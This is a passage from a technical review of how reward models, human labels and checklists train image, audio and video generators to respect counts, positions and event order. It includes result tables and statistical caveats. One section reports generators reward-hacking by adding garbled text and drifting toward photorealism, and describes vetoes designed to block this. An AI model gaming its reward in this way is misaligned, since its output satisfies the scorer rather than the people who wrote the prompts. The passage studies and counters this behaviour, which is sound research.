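In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) targeted object positions with ordinary pairs of pictures. GPT-5 wrote a detailed prompt, such as one placing a frying pan on the left burner of a stove and a kettle on the right, and then a second version with one or more spatial relations changed. The same image generator made a picture from each version. Human reviewers discarded a pair if the first picture broke the original prompt or if the two layouts were effectively the same. This left 80,000 pairs in which the first picture matches the original prompt better than the second.

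The pictures differ, so their appeal does not cancel exactly. But they come from the same generator and nearly the same prompt, so neither should be consistently more attractive. In the check-rate model, this means g varies from pair to pair but averages about zero.

Tang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model called SpatialScore and tested it on 365 new pairs made in the same way:

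| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 46.3% |
| ImageReward | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.2% |
| HPSv3 | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% |
| SpatialScore | 95.8% |

SpatialScore and HPSv3 both build on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned from preference pairs with a similar Bradley–Terry method. HPSv3 had more than ten times as many pairs, yet it scored about 30 points lower on this task. The comparison favours SpatialScore because its training pairs closely resemble the test. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is only two or three test pairs. But the gap with HPSv3 is far too large to be chance, and the scoring method can't explain it.

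Reinforcement learning with SpatialScore also improved generation, raising FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Its position score rose from 0.19 to 0.37 and its counting score from 0.70 to 0.88. The gain in counting is surprising, since the training pairs changed only spatial relations. Perhaps a picture can't satisfy a long list of relations if objects are missing or duplicated, so the reward indirectly favoured correct counts.

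### Known answers instead of taste

Pairwise training can therefore teach a reward model about structure, provided that the pairs isolate it. But the preference labels in these experiments were in effect correctness checks, not judgments of overall taste. In CrossPairs, the right prompt comes from an existing annotation and the wrong one from a deliberate change. In SpatialScore, reviewers examined the stated relations, so the check rate was close to 100% by design.

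The check-rate model can roughly estimate what Tang and colleagues' pairs could have taught if raters had simply chosen the picture they liked better. If raters had checked the relation 5% of the time, its weight would again be only 0.08, under the same assumptions as before. With 80,000 pairs, the sampling error would be about 0.007, so the preference would be easy to detect, but a slight difference in appeal could still outweigh it. Isolating a constraint solves the shortage of relevant pairs, and using known answers instead of raters' choices also gives the constraint its full weight.

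Somebody has to supply those answers for each kind of constraint. Neither set of pairs includes conditionals, but the same method could produce pairs that do. For example, a picture of open umbrellas on a sunny street fits "umbrellas only if the sun is shining" but breaks "umbrellas only if it is raining". A reward model would have to check both the weather and the umbrellas to identify which prompt the picture fits.

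## Asking directly about the order of events in sound and video

Sound offers a clean test of whether feedback can teach the order of events. For the prompt "a dog barks, then a door closes", a clip with the door first can sound just as clear and natural as a correct one, so a rater judging general appeal has little reason to prefer either. Researchers have trained text-to-audio generators on several kinds of feedback about such clips. These kinds of feedback differ mainly in whether a person or an automated system checks the order at all.

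### A yes or no for each clip

In *BATON*, Liao, Han and colleagues (2024) asked people directly about the order of sounds in generated clips. GPT-4 combined two or three common sounds into a prompt, such as rain on a surface, then a helicopter, then an engine starting. The audio generator Tango made five clips for each of 962 prompts, and people labelled 2,763 of the clips. For prompts with two sounds, they reported only whether both were present. For prompts with three, they gave a 1 if all three were present in the right order and a 0 otherwise. They could skip unclear clips.

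| Question | Clips | Yes | No | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are both sounds present? | 1,431 | 56.1% | 28.4% | 15.5% |
| Are all three present, in the right order? | 1,332 | 37.8% | 59.4% | 2.8% |

Liao and colleagues describe the 59.4% as clips with the wrong order. But their instructions also required a 0 when a sound was missing, so the true share of ordering errors is probably lower.

They then trained a reward model on the labels. It uses the text and audio encoders of CLAP, the counterpart of CLIP for sound, and a small network turns their combined output into a score r between 0 and 1. Each label y is a verdict on one clip, not a choice between two, so the loss is not the Bradley–Terry one:

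loss = −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r).

A clip with the door before the dog gets y = 0 no matter how good it sounds, so appeal can raise the score only if it happens to correlate with correctness.

The reward model also scored unlabelled clips. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned Tango on the labelled and unlabelled clips, multiplying each clip's ordinary training loss by its reward. They also added the loss on some of Tango's original training data to limit drift. Under this weighting, the generator learns mostly from clips with rewards near 1, but it isn't trained to avoid clips with rewards near 0.

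Forty people, in two groups, rated the results from 1 to 5. The average rating for faithfulness to the prompt rose from 3.83 to 4.41 on three-sound prompts and from 3.70 to 4.42 on two-sound prompts. The average rating for sound quality on three-sound prompts also rose, from 4.15 to 4.68, although the labels did not concern quality.

On the faithfulness scale for three sounds, a 5 means that all three are present in perfect order, a 4 means that all three are present but in the wrong order, and lower scores mean that sounds are missing. An average of 4.41 is possible only if at least 41% of the ratings were 5s. But the earlier average of 3.83 is compatible with many shares of 5s, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer missing sounds rather than better order.

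Fine-tuning on the same clips without the rewards raised CLAP's measure of similarity between clip and prompt only from 35.9% to 37.5%, compared with 41.9% with them. The rewards evidently contributed more than the extra data, though CLAP similarity is a poor measure of order.

BATON shows that targeted human feedback can improve a generator on prompts that describe a sequence of events. It does not test holistic preference, because the raters knew which property to check. The check rate was therefore close to 100% by design, and raters could not let better sound quality make up for a wrong order.

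### Ranking clips by overall similarity

An automatic score for overall similarity is cheaper than human labels, but CLAP, the usual one, barely distinguishes the order of events. *T2A-Feedback* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested CLAP on recordings paired with a correct caption and the same caption with the events reversed. CLAP scored the correct caption higher 49.6% of the time for two events and 53.7% for three, where guessing would give 50%.

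In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024) used CLAP to build Audio-Alpaca, a set of 15,025 pairs of preferred and rejected audio clips, without human labels. In about 5,700 pairs, both clips were made from the same prompt and ranked by their CLAP similarity to it. For the rest, GPT-4 altered the prompt, and the clip made from the altered version was labelled as worse. These pairs were kept only if the clip from the original prompt also had a higher CLAP score by a set margin. In 4,752 of them, the alteration was meant to change the order of events.

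So Audio-Alpaca contains some noisy information about order, even though the score that filters it can hardly detect order. For example, one original prompt describes a man speaking and then a sewing machine turning on and off. Of the five alterations that Majumder and colleagues list, two reverse the order, two replace the sewing machine or the man, and one keeps the order: "The sound of a sewing machine is heard after a man's voice." The clips add more noise, because Tango often got the order wrong or left out a sound even when the prompt was right.

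Majumder and colleagues trained Tango on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry idea to the generator without a separate reward model. Listeners' ratings of relevance to the prompt rose from 3.77 to 4.07 out of 5. An automatic measure of ordering errors barely changed, from 0.882 to 0.87, and was 0.88 after training without the pairs with altered sequences. Relevance also rose about as much on prompts without a time sequence (3.88 to 4.16) as on prompts with one (3.67 to 3.99). The clips clearly matched their prompts better, but there is little sign that better ordering was the reason.

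### Separate scores for presence, order and quality

Wang and colleagues replaced the single similarity score with three. For the prompt about the dog and the door, their system works as follows:

1. A language model splits the prompt into "a dog barks" and "a door closes".
2. A sound-separation model extracts a track for each event from the clip.
3. CLAP compares each track with its own event, and the lowest match becomes the presence score.
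4. The system finds where each track first becomes loud, and compares the order of these starting times with the order in the prompt, using Kendall's tau.
5. A small model trained on human ratings scores the sound quality of the whole clip.

The order score ranked the correct caption above the reversed one 79.1% of the time for two events, but only 57.6% for three. On 100 generated clips, its correlation with human judgements of order was 0.52.

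The researchers scored six clips for each of 41,627 prompts. They then merged the rankings for presence, order and quality into one, so the generator's training data didn't show which of the three had put a clip ahead. The data resemble holistic votes in this respect, except that order always counted toward the merged ranking.

Wang and colleagues compared this dataset with Audio-Alpaca by training the generator Make-an-Audio 2 on each, using either DPO or RAFT, a form of rejection sampling. They tested the models on 100 long prompts with about four events each. Two people compared each trained model's clips with the original model's, judging each property separately. The table shows how often the trained model won.

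| Training data | Method | Presence, people | Sequence, people | Quality, people | Sequence, automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Alpaca | RAFT | 57% | 54% | 53% | 51% |
| T2A-Feedback | RAFT | 61% | 57% | 61% | 52% |
| Audio-Alpaca | DPO | 65% | 64% | 59% | 52% |
| T2A-Feedback | DPO | 68% | 62% | 68% | 64% |

In human ratings, the dataset with its own order score had no clear advantage on order. It was three points ahead with RAFT and two points behind with DPO, and with 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about five points. Its lead was larger on sound quality.

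On the automatic order score, however, T2A-Feedback is 12 points ahead under DPO. That score helped rank the dataset, so training may have taught the generator to raise the score in ways that people do not hear as better order. The score was also barely better than chance on prompts with three events, and most of these prompts have four. The human verdicts have weaknesses too, because two people following a long story may credit a cleaner clip with better order. The datasets also differ in size, prompts and source generators, so it is hard to isolate the effect of scoring order as a separate criterion.

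### A model that listens for each event

*Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following* (Kuan, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. Its judge, a language model that accepts audio input, labels each sound in the prompt as present or absent and then puts the sounds in order. A preferred clip must have every sound in the right order. A rejected clip either lacks a sound or has every sound but in the wrong order.

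The researchers used these pairs to train a generator called TangoFlux with DPO. They also trained it on pairs of the clips with the highest and lowest CLAP similarity, so that only the way of choosing pairs differed. Further runs used Audio-Alpaca, the BATON data, and pairs from a variant in which the judge only captioned each clip and a text model compared the caption with the prompt. The results below are for prompts with three sounds.

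| Source of the training pairs | All sounds present | Right order, if all present | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original generator) | 48.3% | 67.9% | 32.8% |
| BATON | 49.8% | 69.3% | 34.5% |
| CLAP similarity | 54.4% | 68.6% | 37.3% |
| judge's caption | 53.6% | 70.7% | 37.9% |
| Audio-Alpaca | 57.2% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| judge's verdicts on presence and order | 69.1% | 79.6% | 55.0% |

Ranking by similarity raised presence by six points and order by less than one. Checking both directly raised them by about 21 and 12 points. The generator trained on verdicts met both requirements 18 points more often than the one trained on similarity. If it had been no better at order than that generator, it would have met both 47.4% of the time (0.691 × 0.686), so about 10 points of its lead came from presence and about 8 from order.

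Most of the benefit disappeared in the caption variant, even though the judge heard the same kinds of clips. This suggests that a capable listener is not enough, since a short caption can leave out a sound or blur the order. We can conclude less about human labels in general from BATON's weak result, because its labels cover far fewer clips, all from an older generator.

Checking the order directly helped more when prompts had more sounds. With two sounds, the order was right 96.1% of the time after training on verdicts and 93.4% after training on similarity. With four sounds, the figures were 44.6% and 32.9%. The better generator still produced all four sounds in the right order for only 18.4% of prompts.

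The judge used for training makes mistakes. It put three spliced-together sounds in the right order 84.7% of the time, and four sounds 62.3%. A larger model from the same family measured the results in the table, so errors the two models share could inflate the gains. But when three people checked 150 generated clips, the larger model agreed with them on 89.8% of verdicts about presence and 93.5% of verdicts about order.

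Human raters also gave the generator trained on verdicts the highest average relevance score, 4.28 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the one trained on similarity and 3.39 for the original. Overall quality stayed between 3.3 and 3.4. These ratings cover only 50 samples and do not separate whether events occurred in the right order from whether they occurred at all.

A simpler alternative is to ask an audio model one broad question. In *Resonate*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a clip contained the sound events described in the prompt, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward in GRPO. Listeners' ratings of relevance rose from 3.37 to 3.83. When a newer model judged the clips using a similar question, training with this reward scored 0.737, compared with 0.711 for training with CLAP as the reward. The question does not mention order, though, and a clip with the door before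 the dog still contains both events. Li and colleagues report no separate results for order.

### The comparison that is still missing

No study seems to have collected both holistic preferences and order-specific labels from people for the same clips and then trained a generator on each. BATON has only the order-specific labels. T2A-Feedback's annotators rated three properties separately but gave no overall judgement. Kuan and colleagues used CLAP similarity in place of a holistic judgement, which is a poor substitute because CLAP can hardly tell one order from the other, while people can but may not check.

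BATON's clips would suit such a study. Five clips for each prompt allow ten pairs, so the 1,332 clips for three-sound prompts give about 2,660 pairs. Perhaps 1,000 of these pair a correct clip with an incorrect one. Under the check-rate model's assumptions, one preference vote on each of those pairs would be enough to detect a check rate of about 12% or more. Raters might well check more often than that, since they have to listen to a short clip from start to finish. To study order alone, the researchers would first have to separate clips with the wrong order from those with a missing sound.

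### Checking the order of events in video

In video, researchers have good tools for checking order but have hardly used them for training. One approach relies on temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A prompt for a traffic light that turns red and later green could include the requirement

eventually (red and, at a later moment, green).

The language handles conditionals too, for example "always (if it rains, then eventually an umbrella opens)".

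*Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker built on this basis, called NeuS-V. A language model translates the prompt into temporal logic, and a vision-language model estimates which conditions hold in each short run of frames. A verification program then computes the probability that the whole sequence meets the requirement. The logic is exact, but the vision-language model can misread a frame. For four video generators, NeuS-V's scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.62 with ratings from people told to separate visual quality from the match with the prompt. Sharan and colleagues mention training only as a future use.

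Later work applied temporal logic without training. *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025) uses NeuS-V's feedback to edit faulty videos. *Temporal Specification Guidance for Text-to-Video Generation* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) steers the generator, while it makes the video, towards frames that would satisfy the formula. Across five generators, this raised the share of videos that met their requirements by 9.5 to 20 points, to 46.8% for the best one. Changes of state improved most, with success on two-state transitions rising from 35% to 71%. Success rose by only about two points on prompts in which three things appear in order, to about 12%, and on prompts in which one event must trigger another, to about 17%.

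In the nearest training experiments, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) and Liu et al. (*Wan-R1*, 2026) train video generators with rewards that programs can check against exact rules. They do this for the narrower purpose of solving reasoning tasks, not for getting the order of events right in ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues found that splitting the reward into parts helped most where the generator rarely succeeded.

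Raters in video preference training usually answer a broader question than whether events happen in the right order. For a standard baseline in *DenseDPO* (2025), annotators chose the better video by weighing prompt match, visual quality and consistency over time together, and the paper notes that these factors can conflict. A reward model built with rubrics does not necessarily target order either, and the training experiment in *RewardVerse* (2026) optimises only visual quality. There seems to be no video version yet of the experiment by Kuan and colleagues, which chose training pairs by checking the order of events.

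## Training image generators on preferences, checklists or both

Researchers have trained the same image generator on a reward learned from people's votes, on a checklist, and on both together. This comparison is missing for sound and video. The first set of runs comes from *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Its prompts come from Arena, a public website where people enter prompts and vote on the pictures that different generators make. Several of the researchers work for Arena Intelligence, the company that runs Arena.

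### A checklist with dependent questions

Arena-T2I Hard is a test of 310 real prompts that researchers picked for their length and complexity. The average prompt has about 430 words. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, turns each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions, and a vision-language model answers them for each picture. If an object is missing from the picture, questions about its colour, number or position automatically count as "no". The share of "yes" answers is the picture's faithfulness score.

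For "a cake with four red candles on top", the questions might work like this:

| Question | Depends on | Picture with five red candles | Picture with four strawberries and no candles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cake? | – | yes | yes |
| 2. Are there candles? | – | yes | no |
| 3. Are there exactly four candles? | 2 | no | no (not asked) |
| 4. Are the candles red? | 2 | yes | no (not asked) |
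| 5. Are the candles on the cake? | 1 and 2 | yes | no (not asked) |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Without the dependencies, a careless judge might mark the strawberries' number, colour and position as correct. The second picture would then also score 0.8.

A wrong count usually lowers the score only a little, because it fails one question out of five here and one out of about 30 on a typical hard prompt. A missing object, by contrast, also fails every question that depends on it. A wrong count lowers the score more when other questions depend on the count. For example, one Arena prompt describes the Hindu god Vishnu with eight arms, four on each side, and specifies what each hand should hold or show. The eight questions about the hands seem to depend on the two about having four arms on each side, because a judge that answered "no" to both skipped all eight.

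Judges also had trouble with the arms themselves. When it answered one question at a time, Gemini 3 Flash reported four arms on the left and four on the right, but not eight in total. On a larger sample of 1,810 questions, it agreed with a human annotator 93.0% of the time, and Qwen3.5-27B, the judge used for training, agreed 91.9% of the time. Answering "yes" to every question would have matched the annotator 70% of the time, and the two judges recognised only 81% to 85% of the real failures.

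### How well public votes track faithfulness

The researchers tested 11 commercial generators and compared the results with the scores that Arena calculates from public votes:

| Generator | Faithfulness | Arena score | Place by votes among the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 1244 | 1 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 1170 | 3 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 1242 | 2 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 1109 | 10 |
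| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 1132 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 1152 | 4 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 1115 | 9 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 1148 | 6 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 1130 | 8 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 1151 | 5 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 1049 | 11 |

In Ban and colleagues' table, the public ranking has a rank correlation of about 0.65 with faithfulness, so the votes carry some information about faithfulness, although they call the ranking a weak proxy for it. With only 11 systems, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

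The two measures agree mostly at the top and bottom of the table. The same three generators lead on both, and Ideogram 3 is last on both. Among the seven in between, the correlation is slightly negative. Recraft met 79% of the requirements and Hunyuan 61%, but by the usual formula for preference scores, people would choose Hunyuan over Recraft about 56% of the time.

This doesn't necessarily mean that voters overlook errors. Arena's voters judge all kinds of prompts, and the hard prompts are about four times as long as ordinary ones, so a generator that struggles only with very long prompts would lose few votes. The published scores are broken down by visual style and by whether the prompt asks for written text, but not by type of question, so the ranking can't show whether voters reward correct counts. Comparing votes and checklist answers for the same pictures would be a fairer test.

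### One reward or two

Ban and colleagues drew 10,000 ordinary prompts from Arena, with about 18 checklist questions each, and used GRPO with 24 pictures per prompt. They first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) on one reward at a time. One reward was HPSv3, a preference model that Su and colleagues found had lost much of its base model's ability to judge arrangement. Training on HPSv3 raised the HPSv3 score by 33% and cut faithfulness by about 14%. Training on the checklist raised faithfulness by 8% but improved neither of the preference scores they tracked.

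They then trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, on the checklist, and on both:

| Reward | Change in faithfulness | Change in PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore only | −1.1% | – |
| checklist only | +6.8% | −2.5% |
| both | +10.5% | +3.5% |

Surprisingly, training on both rewards improved faithfulness more than training on the checklist alone, possibly because PickScore favours clean, coherent pictures, in which objects are easier for the generator to get right and for the judge to recognise. The difference could also be chance, since each figure comes from a single training run.

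Preference training did not always reduce faithfulness. On Arena-T2I Hard, it sometimes increased it:

| Training | SD3.5-M | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| four preference rewards together | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| fine-tuning on pictures selected by PickScore and the checklist | 0.351 | 0.492 |
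| reinforcement learning on PickScore and the checklist | 0.405 | 0.529 |

PickScore alone helped both generators a little, and HPSv3 hurt one and helped the other. This may be partly because the faithfulness questions cover more than objects and their arrangement. For the Vishnu prompt, they include whether the lighting is warm and ethereal and whether the picture is highly detailed, and a reward for appeal could easily improve both. Adding the checklist still made by far the largest difference. But the rise from 0.446 to 0.529 could come entirely from objects, colours and style, with no improvement in counts. The researchers already have an answer to every question, so they could label the counting questions and report them separately.

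In a blind study with 1,899 votes, people preferred pictures from SD3.5-M trained on both rewards to pictures from six alternatives 64.1% of the time. That average is raised by a 95.5% win rate against the ImageReward version. The margins were smaller against the untrained model (55.9%) and the version trained on PickScore alone (56.2%). The votes recorded overall preferences, so we can't tell from them whether people noticed the better faithfulness, but they do show that adding the checklist didn't make the pictures less appealing.

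### Which questions to ask

Ban and colleagues also varied the checklist and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the resulting pictures on 1,000 prompts. The version that ignored dependencies between questions had a win rate of 45.8% against the standard version. The version that replaced the prompt's own questions with 15 general ones had a win rate of about 46.6%. One of the general questions was whether the number of key objects matched the prompt. To answer it, the judge has to work out the right number, and a mistake about any one object fails the whole question.

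Another version replaced PickScore with a second checklist about appearance, covering lighting, composition and colour. It won 48.3% of comparisons, which is within the noise of an even result, but needed about ten times as much computation. On faithfulness alone, it beat the standard version 60.3% to 39.7%. The researchers had to infer these separate verdicts by searching the judge's written reasoning for keywords, which failed in 30% to 40% of cases.

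### Putting two rewards on one scale

Adding two rewards can make one of them almost irrelevant. Suppose that, across the pictures for one prompt, preference scores have a standard deviation of 2 and faithfulness scores have one of 0.1. If the two are unrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of about 2. A picture that is one standard deviation better on preference then gains an advantage of about 1, while the same improvement on faithfulness gains only 0.05. If the preference scores had a standard deviation of only 0.01, the checklist's faithfulness scores would dominate instead.

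Separate normalisation avoids this by rescaling each reward before adding them:

advantage = Σ weight × (reward − its group mean) / its group standard deviation.

With equal weights, a difference of one standard deviation now counts the same on either reward. The effect of a wrong count therefore depends on how much faithfulness varies among the pictures. With 18 questions, a wrong count lowers faithfulness by 0.056. If the pictures also differ in many other respects, giving faithfulness a standard deviation of 0.1, the error lowers the advantage by about 0.56. If half the pictures have the right count and all score the same on everything else, the error lowers it by 2. The last unmet requirement then produces a strong training signal, but a single mistake by the judge does too.

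In the test, normalising the PickScore and checklist rewards separately beat the plain sum 51.3% to 48.7% overall, which could be chance, but lost 42.8% to 57.2% on faithfulness. Perhaps PickScore varied so little that the plain sum gave the checklist extra weight. A version that normalised each question separately, so that meeting a rarely met requirement would earn a large reward, did worse overall than either. Putting the rewards on equal scales keeps developers from choosing weights by accident, but they still have to decide how much a correct count should matter compared with appeal.

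### Five million votes

In October 2026, much the same team published a larger study, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a reward model on about 5 million Arena votes, starting from the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B. They used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a much stronger generator than those in the earlier study, and repeated the runs with PickScore in place of their reward model.

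The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's on 1,000 prompts. A score of 0.5 means no overall change.

| Training reward | Arena reward model: Gemini 3.5 Flash / GPT-5.4 | PickScore: Gemini 3.5 Flash / GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| preference only | 0.507 / 0.417 | 0.461 / 0.517 |
| preference and checklist | 0.589 / 0.557 | 0.577 / 0.537 |
| the same, plus a penalty for unrequested content on all prompts | 0.605 / 0.556 | 0.520 / 0.499 |
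| the same, with the penalty only on strict prompts | 0.642 / 0.561 | 0.581 / 0.611 |
| the same, plus vetoes against known hacks | 0.635 / 0.567 | 0.571 / 0.585 |
| average of the last two models | 0.660 / 0.572 | 0.626 / 0.623 |

The generator trained on the checklist alone scored 0.366 with Gemini as judge and 0.367 with GPT-5.4, so both judges preferred the original generator. The checklist-trained generator's pictures had less detail and sometimes lacked the style or scenery specified in the prompt.

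The intervals around these figures are about 0.025 either way, which covers variation between prompts but not between training runs. Every result comes from a single random seed. The researchers also chose the best of five checkpoints for each run using the same 1,000 prompts, which probably makes all the win rates slightly too high. On 791 prompts from another source, the order was similar but the gains were smaller. Preference alone scored 0.527, preference with the checklist 0.556, and the version with the penalty on strict prompts 0.563.

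Preference training alone also made the pictures less faithful. With either reward model, the trained generator lost more than half of its comparisons with the original on faithfulness, and it lost more often as training went on. The reward models may have given rarely checked constraints too little weight, or been unable to recognise them. A shortage of votes is an unlikely cause, because if 2% of pairs differ in a given constraint, as assumed earlier, 5 million votes are enough to detect a check rate of about 1.2%.

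More votes did help when the checklist was there too. Ban and colleagues repeated the version with the penalty on strict prompts, using reward models from earlier points in training:

| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
| about 5 million | 0.642 |

The generator trained with 10,000 votes and the checklists did at least as well as the one trained with 5 million votes alone. These are overall win rates, so we can't tell whether the additional votes improved faithfulness or only appeal. The advantage of more votes also depends on the judge. With the penalty on strict prompts, the generator trained on the Arena reward model did better against the original than the PickScore version when Gemini judged, but worse when GPT-5.4 did.

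### When an extra object is a mistake

A checklist about requested content rewards a generator for showing each item clearly, even if that means adding something. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on both preferences and the checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

Ban and colleagues therefore added a second checklist for things that should be absent, which they call a constraint reward. It includes the prompt's explicit prohibitions and a general question about whether the picture is free of prominent unrequested objects or details. Conditional constraints such as "umbrellas only if it is raining" need questions like these.

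But additions are not always mistakes, so a language model labelled each training prompt as strict, neutral or open. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention. The constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, about 31% of the total. When the researchers applied it to all prompts, the generator removed harmless scenery and sometimes left a flat white background. Two of the researchers checked 400 labels and agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. They considered 122 of the prompts strict, and the model had labelled 100 of those as strict.

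With the Arena reward model, adding this reward on strict prompts raised the win rate by about five points according to Gemini but by less than half a point according to GPT-5.4. With PickScore, the gain was almost zero according to Gemini and about seven points according to GPT-5.4. The evidence for limiting the penalty to strict prompts is more consistent. The limited penalty beat a penalty on all prompts in all four comparisons, although the difference was very small with the Arena reward model and GPT-5.4 as the judge.

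### Vetoes against reward hacking

The researchers examined 205 failures of their best model at that stage and found two recurring kinds of reward hacking. The generator added garbled writing to pictures, such as nonsense letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style, such as that of the Swedish illustrator Elsa Beskow.

The judge answers a fixed question for each problem. For garbled text, it looks at one picture. For photorealism, it compares the picture with one that the original generator made from the same prompt, because a shift in style is hard to detect from a single picture.

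A detected problem vetoes the preference reward by setting a positive normalised preference score to zero and leaving a negative one unchanged. A picture with garbled writing and a score of +1.2 therefore gets 0, while a clean picture gets no bonus. With the Arena reward model, Gemini scored the veto version 0.635, against 0.526 for a version that added a reward for passing the checks. With PickScore, the scores were 0.571 and 0.419. The veto only removes the benefit of a known exploit, so it doesn't give the generator a new score to exploit as an added reward does.

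With the vetoes, faithfulness was the reason for 16% of the generator's wins, up from 9%, and clean text for 9%, up from 3%. The vetoes did not raise the overall win rate, which was 0.642 without them. Averaging the weights of the two models combined some of their strengths and gave the best result in the study.

A veto might also suit exact constraints. When rewards are added together, a very attractive cake with five candles can outscore a plain one with the requested four. If a wrong count cancelled any positive preference score, extra appeal could not make up for it. Ban and colleagues did not test such a veto, and it would need a judge that counts reliably, since a false alarm would cancel the reward for a good picture.

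### A stronger generator and live votes

Preference training did more damage to Ideogram 4, which was already the highest-rated open model on Arena. Training on preference alone, with the Arena reward model, gave a win rate of only 0.266 against the original when Gemini was the judge. Adding the checklist raised this to 0.401, and adding the constraint reward on strict prompts raised it to 0.553. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the same three versions scored 0.285, 0.579 and 0.623. Preference alone therefore made the generator much worse under both judges, while adding the checklist made it better than the original only under GPT-5.4. Training also tended to damage the generator's ability to write text in pictures, so every run included another reward for correct text.

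The researchers then entered their best models in Arena's public voting:

| Generator | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1133 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 |

The gains mean that people would choose the trained version over the original about 60% of the time for FLUX.2-dev and about 53% of the time for Ideogram 4. Voters don't mind a generator that has learned from checklists, and may well prefer it. But the researchers did not enter versions trained on preference alone, so the live scores can't show how much of the gain came from the checklists.

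### Checklist weights learned from preferences

Developers could also let people's choices decide how much each question matters. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, trained a vision-language model to answer about 60 questions about a picture. They then fitted a weight for each question to 44,000 human preferences. The reward is the sum of the weights of all the questions with a "yes" answer, and the probability that people prefer picture A is

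σ(Σ weight × (answer for A − answer for B)), with yes = 1 and no = 0.

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to checklist answers instead of the raw picture. If the checklist included a question about the number of objects and raters had counted them in 5% of comparisons, the question's weight would be about 0.08 under the earlier assumptions. A checklist with fitted weights can therefore still give too little weight to constraints that raters rarely check. Its advantages over an ordinary reward model are that the judge checks the count every time, so even a small weight applies consistently, and that developers can see the weight and raise it.

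VisionReward's checklist for pictures has no question about counts or positions. Counts and positions can affect the score mainly through one general question, whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. This question has the largest weight, 2.354. The next largest, for a picture that is not empty, is 0.583. The two weights may not be strictly comparable, because a separate model answers the general question. Matching the prompt still evidently mattered to raters, but we can't tell from the weight which parts of the prompt they checked.

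A weight of zero would not prove that raters neglect what a question checks, either. In VisionReward, 27 of the 60 questions have zero weight, partly because the fitting method removes negative weights and partly because many questions overlap. The question about whether a picture avoids very coarse details has a correlation of 0.25 with people's choices, but its weight is zero because other questions cover much the same thing. A counting question could also get zero weight because it overlaps with the general question.

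Some methods also use preferences to decide which questions to keep. According to Ban and colleagues, *Autorubric-T2I* (2026) does this with a logistic regression that penalises the absolute size of each weight, which sets the least useful weights to exactly zero. Leaving overlaps aside, a question survives only if

share of pairs that differ on it × (win rate of the "yes" picture − 0.5)

exceeds the strength of the penalty. Suppose 20% of pairs differ in blur and the sharper picture wins 60% of the time, for a value of 0.02. If 2% of pairs differ in a count and raters check it 5% of the time, its value is 0.0004, so it would drop out long before blur. Even if raters always counted, the value would be only 0.0076. Such a method can discard a constraint because few prompts contain it, however much people care about it when they do ask for it. A general question about whether all the numbers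 match the prompt would apply to more pairs and have a better chance.

Xu and colleagues found another way to stop appeal from compensating for errors when they trained a video generator with DPO. Choosing pairs by total score lowered the generator's score for matching the prompt from 1.733 to 1.697 but raised its overall score from 4.303 to 4.515. They then used only pairs in which the preferred video was at least as good on every one of nine dimensions, a rule similar to the one IF-RewardBench uses to rank text answers. Training on these pairs raised the prompt-matching score to 1.766 and the overall score to 4.573. They used VisionReward both to choose the pairs and to measure the results, so the gains may partly reflect its errors. The rule also works only for properties that have their own dimension, so a correct colour could still make up for a wrong count within the prompt-matching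 dimension.

### Rewards based on counting and measuring

*SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards counts and positions directly. An object detector finds the objects, and the reward for a count is e^(−|number found − number requested|). If the prompt asks for four candles, a picture with four gets 1, one with five gets 0.37, and one with six gets 0.14. Near misses therefore get partial reward, which helps when the generator rarely gets the number exactly right. For positions, a vision-language model reasons from the detected boxes.

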